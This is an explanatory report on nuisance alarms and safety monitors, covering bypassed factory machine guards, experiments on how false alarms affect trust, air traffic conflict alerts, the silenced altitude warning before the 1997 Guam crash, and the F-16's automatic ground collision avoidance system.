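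The 940 respondents in 2006 attributed just under a quarter of accidents to bypassed devices. This figure is also an opinion, because the insurers' statistics had no code for bypassing. The machines in the 202 inspected cases had had 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents, but Apfeld and colleagues caution that bypassing did not necessarily cause them all. They also had no comparison group of similar machines with working guards, so they could not measure how much bypassing raises the risk.

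Later publications turned the opinion into injury figures. DGUV (2021) cites experts' estimates that bypassing causes a little over a quarter of accidents at machines, and infers several thousand accidents a year. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), reporting on the newer survey, gives about 10,000 injuries a year. But that survey asked only whether an accident or near-accident had ever happened, so it can't provide an annual total. About 26% of respondents knew of at least one accident caused by bypassing, and another 27% knew of a near-accident. Bypassing is therefore a real danger, but nobody has measured how many injuries it causes.

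### The incentive as a design fault

European machinery law requires designers to consider misuse they can reasonably foresee. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025) applies this to guards. If a guard blocks the view or prevents a necessary job, somebody will predictably disable it, and the manufacturer should have dealt with that at the design stage. The guide calls a missing set-up mode a "shortcoming in the design" for which the manufacturer is responsible.

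ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks, makes reducing the motivation to defeat them part of the design process. In a amendment to an earlier edition, ISO (2007) noted that alternative operating modes can remove the temptation to defeat an interlock. The draft of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) has a full clause on reducing the motivation. The current British version, BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2026), is based on that edition.

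In the flowchart that safety equipment maker Pilz reproduces on a poster, the designer first checks whether people have an incentive to defeat the interlock. If they do, the designer tries to remove or reduce it by changing the machine or adding an operating mode. Measures that make the interlock harder to defeat come after that.

To find incentives to bypass a guard, the assessor lists the machine's operating modes, its guards, and every task that people do in the guarded area. *A new app* (2018), from DGUV's research institute IFA, describes two questions that the assessor asks about each task: whether the selected mode permits it, and whether a person can do it without defeating the guard. If either answer is no for any task, the machine is unsafe. The assessor then ranks the benefits that a worker would gain from bypassing the guard, such as a better view, faster work or fewer interruptions,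 and counts even a minor benefit as an incentive.

Suppose that a fenced robot loads parts into a lathe and drops about one in fifty. A technician needs to watch the gripper from close by while it moves, but the robot stops when the gate opens. The designer's remedy is a slow mode. With the gate open, the robot moves at no more than 0.25 m/s, and only while the technician holds down a switch. A camera inside the fence covers faults that appear only at full speed. The assessment before and after might look like this:

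| Question about finding the fault | Automatic mode only | Slow mode and camera added |
|---|---|---|
| Does the mode permit the task? | No | Yes |
| Can the technician do it with the guard working? | No | Yes |
| Would bypassing give a better view? | Yes, much better | Slightly better |
| Would bypassing make the work faster? | Yes, much faster | Slightly faster |
| Would bypassing avoid interruptions? | Yes | No |
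| Result | Unsafe design | Small incentive remains |

The new mode might have failed without the camera, because if the gripper drops parts only at full speed, a technician watching it at 0.25 m/s would never see the fault. Apfeld and colleagues found a similar problem with lathes. The set-up mode turned the workpiece too slowly for some finishing work, so operators bypassed the guard and did that work in automatic mode.

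The method depends on the assessor's knowledge of the work. DGUV's *MaSeM*, a free web application that carries out the assessment, is meant only for people familiar with operating the machine. A designer who has never cleared a jam on the machine could easily leave that task off the list, and the report would then show no incentive to bypass the guard.

The assessment could also help with the robot beside the walkway. Nobody there needs to enter the danger area, so the answer to both questions about the task is yes. But there is a strong incentive to bypass the scanner, because doing so would avoid 40 interruptions an hour. The designer could remove that incentive by moving the walkway 30 centimetres.

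### Why workers do it

The factory surveys give only limited support to the idea that nuisance stops lead workers to bypass guards, although drivers seem to switch off lane warnings for much the same reason. In the 202 German cases, respondents rated how much the guard hindered the work on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very strongly). Restricting the view scored 2.6 on average, while slowing the work and interrupting it each scored about 2.0. Light barriers and similar sensors, which can stop a machine when someone walks past, were also the safeguards that workers bypassed least. However, most of the evidence concerns doors and fences, where the machine usually stops because somebody decided to open the door, so it offers little basis for predicting how workers would treat a scanner that stopped the robot 40 times an hour.

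There is better evidence that guards get in the way of necessary work. In the newer survey, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearance among the tasks for which people most often bypass guards, 52% named set-up and adjustment, and 51% repair. All three often require someone to watch the machine move.

In 2006, workers had bypassed guards during automatic operation on 100 of the 202 machines, and 60 of those provided no safe way to do the manual work involved. Workers had bypassed guards in set-up and other special modes on 82 machines, 63 of which provided no safe way to do the work. An earlier chapter of the same study gives the share without a safe solution as only 30% to 40%, perhaps because it divides by all the machines in the sample. By either count, many operators had no permitted way to do their job.

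This cannot be the whole explanation, because workers also bypassed guards on machines that had a safe provision (40 in automatic operation and 19 in other modes). On the lathes and mills used in automatic operation, workers usually complained that the guard slowed the work. On machining centres, they usually complained that it restricted their view. The researchers found this hard to believe, since coolant and flying chips hide the workpiece even when the door is open.

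In 69% of the cases where workers had bypassed a guard for a particular task, they did not restore it for automatic operation. A difficult set-up does not explain this. A missing set-up mode may give workers a good reason to bypass the guard at first, but leaving it bypassed saves them the trouble of doing it again next time.

That trouble matters more when workers have output targets. In the 2006 questionnaire, respondents gave reasons for bypassing guards in their own words. Of these answers, 22% concerned saving time, 14% time or performance pressure, and 7% higher production. They came mainly from safety experts, who were explaining other people's behaviour. Among the inspected cases, about a quarter of the answers on what the operator gained mentioned faster work or higher output.

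The effects of production targets and guard design on bypassing are hard to separate. If a guard adds ten seconds to each of 100 interventions in a shift, the operator loses about 17 minutes. An operator with time to spare may put up with that, but one who is already behind probably will not. A target gives operators no reason to bypass a guard that takes no time to use, so a quicker guard would also weaken the target's effect.

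Weak supervision is also common. In the newer survey, 51% of respondents knew of a case where a manager was aware that someone had bypassed a safeguard. More than one in five had seen a manufacturer's staff bypass one at the customer's site. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* counts a lack of management commitment as a separate incentive for bypassing, whether managers order it, tolerate it or ignore it.

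In workplaces where managers at least sometimes tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had a bypassed safeguard, compared with 22.9% in other workplaces. Respondents in the first group were also about twice as likely to know of a resulting accident (36.8% against 17.9%). DGUV sees this as a sign that managers have a huge influence.

The comparison cannot prove that. A manager may tolerate bypassing because the machine cannot be repaired any other way, in which case the poor design causes both the tolerance and the accidents. Respondents who knew their company well might also be more likely to have heard about both a manager's attitude and an old accident. Even if managers caused the entire difference, strict supervision would reduce the share of bypassed machines in the tolerant companies by less than a third, from 33% to 22.9%.

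The evidence therefore favours fixing the machine first. A ban on bypassing would be reasonable if the machine had a usable slow mode, but without one the technician at the lathe would have no way to find the fault. Buyers can ask for such a mode before they pay for the machine, but in over half of the 2006 cases, the company had not considered the wishes of operators or maintenance staff when buying.

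Training is a weaker remedy because daily experience contradicts it. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), operators in the 2006 cases rated the danger from the bypassed guard at 2.5 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. The inspectors may exaggerate somewhat because they investigate accidents. But operators are unlikely to learn the true risk from their own experience. If working without a guard gave each operator a 1 in 500 chance of a serious injury every year, about 92% would finish a 40-year career without one and could sincerely say that they had never needed the guard. A company with 500 of these operators would still average about one serious injury a year.

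## Experiments on how people respond to frequent false alarms

Unlike the factory surveys, which collected opinions about guards that somebody had already bypassed, experiments can show how a run of false alarms changes a person's response to the next true one. The researcher decides how many alarms are false and when real trouble comes. The usual prediction is that people who hear many false alarms stop acting on true ones. Psychologists call this the "cry wolf" effect, after the fable and a 1984 book by Shlomo Breznitz.

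People may respond to frequent false alarms in four ways, with very different consequences. They may respond slowly, perhaps because they check the alarm before acting, but the delay matters only if time is short. They may ignore the alarm altogether. They may judge that a particular alarm is wrong and override it, as Tesla drivers did when they pressed the accelerator during needless braking, and this is the right thing to do when the alarm is false. Or they may disable the monitor, which also silences every later true alarm.

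### What each error should damage

Research on alarms separates two kinds of trust, which Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. Compliance is the tendency to take the action that an alert calls for, such as braking at a collision warning. Reliance is the tendency to refrain from acting as long as there is no alert, as the Uber operator in Tempe did when she watched a television show while her car gave no alerts.

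A sensible user would comply with alarms according to how often alarms are right, and rely on silence according to how often silence is right. In the earlier example of a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% per task, only 9% of alarms are right, but silence is right 99.995% of the time. With a stricter threshold that lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, 86% of alarms are right, and silence is still right 99.96% of the time. The user should therefore comply much more readily at the stricter setting, but rely on silence almost equally at both.

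Much of the laboratory work tests the prediction that false alarms reduce only one kind of trust, compliance, and misses reduce only the other, reliance.

### Matching the alarm's reliability

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10% or so responded to all the alarms or to none.

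Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy when true and false alarms look alike. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random 75% of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Responding to every alarm would be right 75% of the time and would miss no true alarms. If only 10% of alarms are true, matching leaves nine out of ten true alarms unanswered. The person should then respond to every alarm if missing a danger is more than nine times as bad as responding needlessly, and otherwise to none. The minority who responded to all alarms or none therefore had the right kind of strategy, although some may have chosen the wrong extreme.

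False alarms also slow people down. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found that operators responded more slowly when a low share of warnings were true.

### An experiment on both kinds of trust

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) report the most detailed test in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two students each used a joystick to stop a ball drifting towards the edges of a box. At the same time, they watched a gauge and pressed a key if its value left a safe range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and the safe range changed every 30 seconds.

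After some practice, each student completed 80 of these 30-second trials, and the gauge showed a failure in half of them. One group had no help. A synthesised voice announced failures to the other three groups, with different errors in each. In the table, d′ is the signal-detection measure of how well the students told failures from normal running, and higher is better. The unaided group's response time is for the same failures, without an alarm.

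| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Failures the aid missed | Response time after a true alarm | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Both faulty aids were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew in advance which error to expect. Misses did not reduce compliance. Students responded to alarms from the miss-prone aid as fast as they did to alarms from the perfect one. When the aid was prone to false alarms, they took four times as long to respond, which was nearly twice as long as students with no aid took.

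Yet the students accepted 93% of the true alarms and rejected 65% of the false ones. Only 56% of this aid's alarms were true, so a student who simply matched that rate would have accepted 56% of true and false alarms alike. These students could check the gauge, which probably took the extra second or so. The false alarms therefore slowed their responses but rarely led them to ignore true alarms, as the fable describes.

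Unexpectedly, false alarms also seemed to reduce reliance. The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely ignore the gauge until they heard an alarm. Their joystick tracking suggests that they kept checking it anyway. In the seconds before any alarm or failure, their tracking error averaged 243, compared with 182 in the miss-prone group and 98 and 131 in the other two groups. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, whereas misses reduce only reliance. The difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant, so the evidence that false alarms were worse overall than misses comes from the gauge task.

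The students may instead have tracked poorly because they were glancing at the gauge before the alarm, so that they could judge it when it came. They had good reason to do so, since the voice spoke in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Dixon and colleagues consider this possibility, but note that any such preparation did not make the decisions faster. They also suggest that frequent sounds are themselves distracting, and that people notice false alarms more than misses and so come to regard the whole aid as faulty.

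Studies with pilots have found different effects on reliance. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of people flying a simulated drone with a monitor that was 60% reliable. Frequent false alarms drew their gaze towards the instruments and away from their other tasks, which fits the students' results. But in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which tested warnings of nearby air traffic, pilots complied less when there were more false alerts and did better on their other task. False alarms reduced compliance across these experiments, while their effect on reliance seems to depend on the task.

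### The 70% estimate

Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled earlier experiments and estimated that people do worse with an aid than without one when it is less than about 70% reliable. The students' results are broadly consistent with this estimate. Students whose aid was 60% reliable and prone to false alarms were worse at detecting failures than students who had no aid. Those with the miss-prone aid, which was equally reliable, were not significantly worse at detecting failures than the unaided group.

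Designers cannot use 70% as a target for a robot's monitor, because "reliability" here means the share of all cases in which the aid is right. This measure works in a laboratory where half the trials contain a failure. But if trouble occurs in 1 task in 1,000, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9% reliable even though it detects none of the trouble. The share of alarms that are true would be a better guide to how people are likely to respond, but the 70% estimate cannot be converted into a minimum for that share.

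### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers have far more at stake than students in a laboratory. Their software projects aircraft paths and raises a conflict alert when two aircraft seem about to come too close. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five control facilities. They determined whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed its path in response, how long that took, and whether the aircraft came closer together than the rules allow.

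Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. The researchers found no evidence that controllers at facilities with more false alerts responded to fewer true ones or responded later, as the fable of the boy who cried wolf would suggest. They also found no increase in aircraft coming too close to each other.

One reason is that controllers often acted before the alert. They were already watching the aircraft and had the alert as a backup to their own judgement, so they had less need to decide whether to believe it. Controllers can also often see why a false alert occurred, whereas the students' false alarms had no such explanation. For example, a controller may tell a climbing aircraft to level off below another one. Software that assumes the climb will continue will predict a conflict, and the alert will count as false when the aircraft levels off as instructed. Such an alert gives the controller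 no reason to think the software is broken.

The result is reassuring but not conclusive. Five facilities are very few for detecting a trend, and they may differ in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts. Radar tracks also show only what the aircraft did, so a turn the controller had already decided on can look like a response to the alert.

Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts were nuisances in en-route facilities, which handle aircraft between airports, and 44% in terminal facilities, which handle aircraft near airports. They based these estimates partly on how often and when air traffic controllers responded, so a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored could be counted as a nuisance. The figures are therefore unsuitable for testing the cry-wolf effect.

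Low response rates are hard to interpret. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, but many of those alerts were very brief, so the controllers did not necessarily ignore them.

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts from 11 months in the upper airspace of West Africa. It suggests that air traffic controllers may start to ignore alerts if false conflict alerts are frequent and sound the same as the system's other alarms.

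### Drivers and remote supervisors

Recent experiments with automated vehicles have not replicated the finding that false alarms do more damage than misses. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, put 60 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself at up to 70 km/h and was supposed to ask the driver to take over when there was an obstacle ahead. Each 18-minute drive contained 15 events, and the car classified 93%, 80% or 60% of them correctly. Its errors were all false alarms in some drives and all misses in others. Half the participants also had to search for a letter on a tablet.

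At the two lower levels of reliability, drivers trusted the car less after misses than after false alarms. A miss also made them 0.41 seconds slower at the next takeover, enough time for the car to travel another 8 metres. After a false alarm they were 0.14 seconds faster, but this difference could be due to chance. These results fit poorly with both the simple theory and the cry-wolf effect, because a miss should make drivers watch the road more closely and respond sooner.

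The experiment also shows the danger of relying on a system that is nearly always right. When the car was 93% reliable and drivers had the tablet task, they took 4.5 seconds to take over after a warning and 6.1 seconds when the car failed to detect the obstacle. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 30 metres in the extra 1.6 seconds.

Several differences could explain why these drivers reacted differently from the students. In the simulator, a miss left an obstacle in the driver's path, while a false alarm led only to an unnecessary takeover. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) makes the same point about trains, where a false alarm may cause only a delay. Drivers could also see immediately that the road was empty, whereas the students had to work out what the gauge showed. And the drivers experienced far fewer false alarms, about ten each over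 six drives, compared with 32 in 40 minutes for the students.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, also report more trust in false-alarm events than in misses. Their 30 participants approached a foggy junction in a simulated car that advised them to brake or drive on, and had about seven seconds to choose. The comparison does not isolate the effect of errors, because "false-alarm events" included every approach to an empty junction and "miss events" every approach to a pedestrian, even when the car's advice was correct. For the group whose car was 100% reliable, no event contained an error. Some of the difference in trust may reflect the presence of a pedestrian.

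Trust may also recover quickly when little is at stake. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, then bet either on its next attempt or on a fair coin, with $2 to lose. When the robot succeeded right after a failure, they were as willing to bet on it as when it succeeded with no failure beforehand. Chen and Liu's drivers, by contrast, never fully regained their trust after several errors. The viewers had no alarms to judge and no obstacle in front of them, so their bets are weak evidence of how they would treat a faulty monitor.

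*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a robotaxi control room. Twenty-four people each watched simulated fleets of three to nine automated vehicles and decided when to pass a stopped vehicle to another operator for help. They intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle requested help (compliance) and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not (reliance). The experiment did not vary how often the requests were false, so it did not test whether needless requests would reduce compliance.

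Bogg and Birrell's experiment did reveal a different source of unnecessary interventions. Normally, the border around a vehicle's video turned amber after the vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds, which meant the stop was probably temporary. When the researchers left out this signal for one stop in each session, people intervened more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help. The researchers had expected them to overlook stuck vehicles instead. People had apparently learned to expect the signal and took its absence as a sign of a fault. However, the altered stop was always the vehicle's last, so its timing may have contributed to the extra interventions.

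People also intervened more the longer a vehicle stood still. More than half of their unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out. Intervening had no downside for them in the experiment, but in a real control room each intervention would occupy another operator. Several participants asked for more information about the passengers, which would let them judge a long stop without calling anyone.

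### Switching the monitor off

The laboratory experiments measured how fast people responded and, in some cases, whether they accepted or rejected each alarm. The air-traffic study likewise measured missing and delayed responses. None of the laboratory experiments let people turn the monitor off. The evidence on disabling safety devices comes from elsewhere, including bypassed factory guards, lane warnings that many drivers switched off, and the altitude warning that officials had inhibited at Guam before an airliner crashed there in 1997.

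People may also disable a monitor for reasons other than distrust. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment slowed down because they doubted the alarms, but a technician who trusts a gate switch may still bypass it because the robot has to move with the gate open. Annoyance can build up over months, whereas the laboratory sessions lasted about an hour. A person who disables a monitor also decides only once, and then no longer gets the true alarms that might change their mind.

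Switching a monitor off can do much more harm than rejecting some of its alarms. If a machine raises five true alarms a year, a worker who rejects 7% of them, as the students did, will miss about one every three years, while a worker who has switched the monitor off will miss all five every year. To find out when people switch monitors off, researchers would have to give participants an off switch, make each false alarm interrupt work they are paid to finish, and run the experiment for weeks.

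## Ground-collision warnings and automatic recovery in aircraft

In 1997, an airliner hit a hill on Guam after the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had silenced a warning system meant to prevent such crashes because it gave too many nuisance alarms. The US Air Force also had too many nuisance ground warnings in its fighters. It solved the problem with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which waits until almost no time is left to avoid a crash, then automatically steers the aircraft away from the ground.

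### The silenced warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, descended too early on its approach to Guam and struck Nimitz Hill, about three miles from the airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) gives the probable cause as the captain's failure to properly brief and fly the approach and the other crew members' failure to monitor him. It lists the FAA's decision to inhibit the altitude warning as one of the contributing factors.

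That warning, called the minimum safe altitude warning, runs on air traffic controllers' radar computers. When an aircraft drops below a stored minimum altitude, or seems about to, the controller sees and hears an alert and has to pass it on by radio.

The FAA installed the system at Guam in 1990 to cover a radius of 55 nautical miles (102 km) around the radar. In March 1993, its technicians prepared software that blocked every alert within 54 nautical miles (100 km). Guam's radar facility submitted the change, the FAA's regional office approved it, and the agency's technical centre in New Jersey built the final version, which took effect in February 1995. The change left warnings only in the outermost nautical mile and removed 96% of the protected area, including all of Guam.

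According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), the offices involved reportedly agreed on this as a temporary measure until they found a better solution, but nobody documented the agreement. The measure was still in place two and a half years later. FAA inspectors noted it in July 1995 as an "informational" item that required no action. New software in April 1996 kept the same setting, and the inspectors' April 1997 report did not mention it.

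The FAA already knew that blocking alerts was risky. In 1989, a Boeing 737 hit transmission cables near Kansas City's airport in an area where the FAA had blocked the warning. By October 1993, before the Guam software took effect, the agency had issued guidance on keeping such areas as small as possible.

### What a working alarm might have done

In a simulation with the original settings, the system raised an alert 64 seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that this was enough time for the approach controller to tell the airport tower, the tower to tell the crew, and the crew to avoid the hill.

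Several steps in that chain could have failed. The approach controller had stopped monitoring the flight after handing it over to the tower, and the tower had no certified radar display. When the aircraft's own ground-proximity system warned of a high sink rate nine seconds before impact, the first officer dismissed the alert, replying "sink rate okay". Still, an audible alarm could have alerted a controller who was not looking at the screen, and a minute would have left time to repeat the message.

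A second warning system, on the approach controller's other display, was still working. It gave a visual alert about six seconds before impact, but nobody acted on it. The NTSB found that an aggressive climb started six seconds before impact might have cleared the hill. However, the alert came too late for two controllers to relay it and the crew to respond.

The FAA restored the main system 17 days after the crash, after adjusting its settings to reduce false alerts. Controllers then had about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, the system would have produced about 16,000 nuisance alarms while it was blocked. If each had taken ten seconds of a controller's attention, together they would have taken about 45 hours. Under the cost rule, even a modest chance of preventing the crash, which killed 228 people, would have justified those hours.

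The original nuisance rate was presumably higher, and alarms can distract controllers from other aircraft. But the FAA could have lowered that rate without giving up almost all warnings, since it adjusted the settings within weeks once the work became urgent.

Milder ways of reducing false alarms can also cause misses. At Washington's Dulles airport, the warning sounded only after two radar readings, or three predicted ones, below a 500-foot alert altitude. When a Learjet crashed short of the runway in June 1994, killing all 12 people on board, the radar had recorded only one reading below that altitude. The crash came before the count was complete, and requiring several alarms in a row has the same drawback in robots. The runway's position in the system was also slightly wrong.

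The FAA had taken the warning out of service at Aspen, in the Rocky Mountains, because the terrain caused so many false alerts, though it had informed pilots of this. A ground warning is more valuable in mountains, but more normal flights there pass close to the ground.

### Why fighter pilots stopped listening

Fighter pilots fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, so an altitude warning can easily go off during a normal flight. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported that pilots quickly learned to "tune out" such warnings or turned the systems off. A former F-16 pilot on the website Fighter Sweep recalls that the older warning usually worked, though late or at very low altitude, and that it also gave some false calls to pull up.

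*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains that the difficulty with a warning is that it has to leave the pilot time to react. Suppose a fighter is banked and diving at 30 degrees at 250 metres per second. Rolling its wings level takes a second and uses up 125 metres of height. A pull-up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times as heavy as normal, uses up roughly another 210 metres. The recovery must begin at about 335 metres, 2.7 seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground.

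A pilot who needs two seconds to notice and respond to a warning must get it at 585 metres. If the pilot already intends to pull up at 450 metres, every such dive sets off a nuisance warning. An automatic system does not need the two seconds, so it can wait until 335 metres and never interrupt this pilot.

An automatic system can also save pilots who cannot respond. Griffin and colleagues note that pilots missed warnings because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious from high g-forces, and that extra training did not prevent these crashes.

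### How Auto GCAS decides to act

The system repeats the following steps throughout the flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, with a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up.
2. It uses satellite positioning to find the aircraft on a digital terrain map, then scans an area ahead. The area is normally fan-shaped, bends into a turn, and becomes an octagon in a steep dive because the aircraft could come out in any direction.
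3. It divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each. This gives a simple side view of the terrain with a built-in margin, since the aircraft may pass over a lower part of the strip.
4. It lays the predicted path over this side view. If they touch anywhere, it requests a recovery.
5. Separate software checks that the system's components are healthy enough for a safe recovery. If they are, the flight controls roll the aircraft level and pull up, cancelling the pilot's inputs where necessary.
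6. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the pilot gets control back.

The first step is the main difference from an ordinary altitude alarm. The system checks whether the planned escape would still work, rather than whether the aircraft is low or the dive is steep, so a pilot can fly very low over flat ground without triggering it.

Two arrows on the pilot's display move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the trigger point, so the pilot can pull up before the automatic recovery starts. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, warn that pilots could also use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would.

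### Why avoiding collisions comes last

The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot's mission, and to prevent collisions with the ground. If preventing a collision would conflict with either of the first two requirements, the system stays inactive.

FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that preventing ground collisions comes last among the system's priorities because pilots turn off a system that constantly interferes, leaving them unprotected. Needless pull-ups could also distract or disorient a pilot.

 

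Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes how a pilot from an allied air force lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training manoeuvre on 5 May 2016. The automatic recovery system rolled the aircraft upright and recovered it. If an earlier run of needless pull-ups had led the pilot to switch the system off, the aircraft would have crashed.

### Measuring the pilots' own limit

To find out what counts as interference, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up when they reached their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.

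Lyons and colleagues use the term "nuisance budget" for the time between the earliest moment pilots would accept a takeover and the last moment the aircraft's hardest recovery would just clear the ground. The system has to act within that interval.

Suppose pilots in the dive described above regard any takeover higher than 450 metres as a nuisance. The last possible recovery starts at 335 metres, so the system has 115 metres of height, or 0.9 seconds, in which to take over. The combined errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted path must fit within that margin. If they could add up to 200 metres, the designers would have to accept either nuisance recoveries or crashes.

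Earlier researchers defined a nuisance by height above the ground. Lyons and colleagues report that a time limit works for all aircraft, because the predicted recovery already reflects how well each aircraft manoeuvres. Pilots also wanted the recovery to be aggressive, since a gentle one would have to start earlier.

| | Guam altitude warning | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what must respond | Two controllers and the crew | The flight controls |
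| When it acts | 64 seconds before impact, in the simulation | Just before recovery becomes impossible |
| Who puts up with nuisance alarms | Controllers | Pilots |
| Who is in danger after a miss | Passengers and crew | Pilots |
| How the operator reduced nuisance alarms | Blocked alerts in 96% of the area | Delayed the response to suit pilots' own limits |

The pilots who helped set the limit for Auto GCAS had good reason to weigh both errors, because they would suffer from either. At Guam, the facility asked for fewer alarms because they were a nuisance to its staff, but the danger of reducing them fell on the people aboard the aircraft.

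### Flight tests and rescues

In the autumn of 1998, an American and Swedish team flew more than 350 test manoeuvres in 29 flights, including dives at the ground and at mountainsides. The Air Force could not then afford the necessary hardware, but later upgrades to the F-16 made the system practical. A second programme tested an updated version between 2007 and 2010.

Griffin and colleagues report that tests showed the automatic recovery system could prevent every type of past F-16 ground collision that occurred with the landing gear up, without interfering with the aircraft's missions. Lyons and colleagues give a design goal of preventing up to 98% of past incidents. Both claims concern accidents the designers already knew about, so they are weaker evidence that the system would prevent new kinds.

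The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in 2014 and to F-35s in 2019. By July 2020, it had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop it. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said it had saved at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). That would be two more aircraft in over six years, compared with ten in the first six. Rescues may have become rarer, or the company's total may be out of date.

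These totals are more convincing than they would be for an early warning, because a pilot warned ten seconds before impact may have been about to pull up anyway. Auto GCAS usually takes over after the point at which pilots choose to recover, so a crash was probably close.

But the totals leave out nuisance recoveries and any ground collisions that the system failed to prevent. The Air Force does not appear to have published either number, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of recoveries were necessary or what share of crashes the system prevents. An AFRL specialist says the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16 models that carry it. That claim does not cover older F-16s with analogue flight controls, which could not run the system and numbered about 1,400 in 2012.

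Israel is also buying Auto GCAS for its F-16s, and the US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

### What pilots said about it

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The most important reason they gave for trusting the system was that it avoided false alarms. They especially did not want it to interfere with their flying, and they became much more accepting once they worried less about this. They also valued its reliability in tests, the arrows that showed when it was about to act, and a recovery manoeuvre that matched their own training.

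Pilots can switch the system off, but the interviews do not show how often they do. The test pilots were also unusual because they had repeatedly watched the system work under controlled conditions. Two of the researchers came from organisations that had helped develop or test it, which may have made some pilots less willing to criticise it.

Research with operational pilots followed. Hickey's *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* used a survey of 142 F-16 pilots, taken shortly after the system entered service, to model what led them to accept it. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a longer study, asking among other things how the system's reputation and stories about it had shaped their opinions. Pilots who had never experienced a recovery could therefore come to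 trust the system more after hearing about a well-known rescue, or less after hearing about a needless recovery.

What pilots say in surveys and interviews may differ from what they do. A count of flights with the system switched off would be better evidence of whether late triggering solved the problem Huffman and colleagues described.

### Can robots wait as long?

Waiting until the last safe moment works for Auto GCAS because the ground stays still, engineers understand the recovery manoeuvre well, and the system can locate the aircraft without interpreting camera images. Many robots lack at least one of these advantages.

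The factory robot beside the walkway already uses a kind of last-moment rule, but it still stops needlessly for nearly everyone who passes because it has to allow for the chance that they will walk straight at it. It could safely stop later only if it could predict people's movements far more reliably.

Aircraft designers face a similar problem with mid-air collisions. AFRL has tested a version of the system that also avoids other aircraft at the last moment, but it requires the aircraft to continually exchange their positions and speeds. At the time of AFRL's account, the lack of a suitable data link was still an obstacle. Robots cannot rely on a similar exchange with pedestrians, who do not broadcast their plans.

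For a car, the recovery manoeuvre is usually braking, and the stopping distance depends on the road. At 50 km/h, a car needs 12 metres to stop on a dry road where it can brake at 8 m/s², and 24 metres on a slippery road that allows only 4 m/s². If it waits until an obstacle is 12 metres away on the slippery road, it will hit the obstacle at about 35 km/h. If it always allows for a slippery road, it will brake nearly a second too early on a dry one. Measuring the grip would reduce needless braking without adding crashes.

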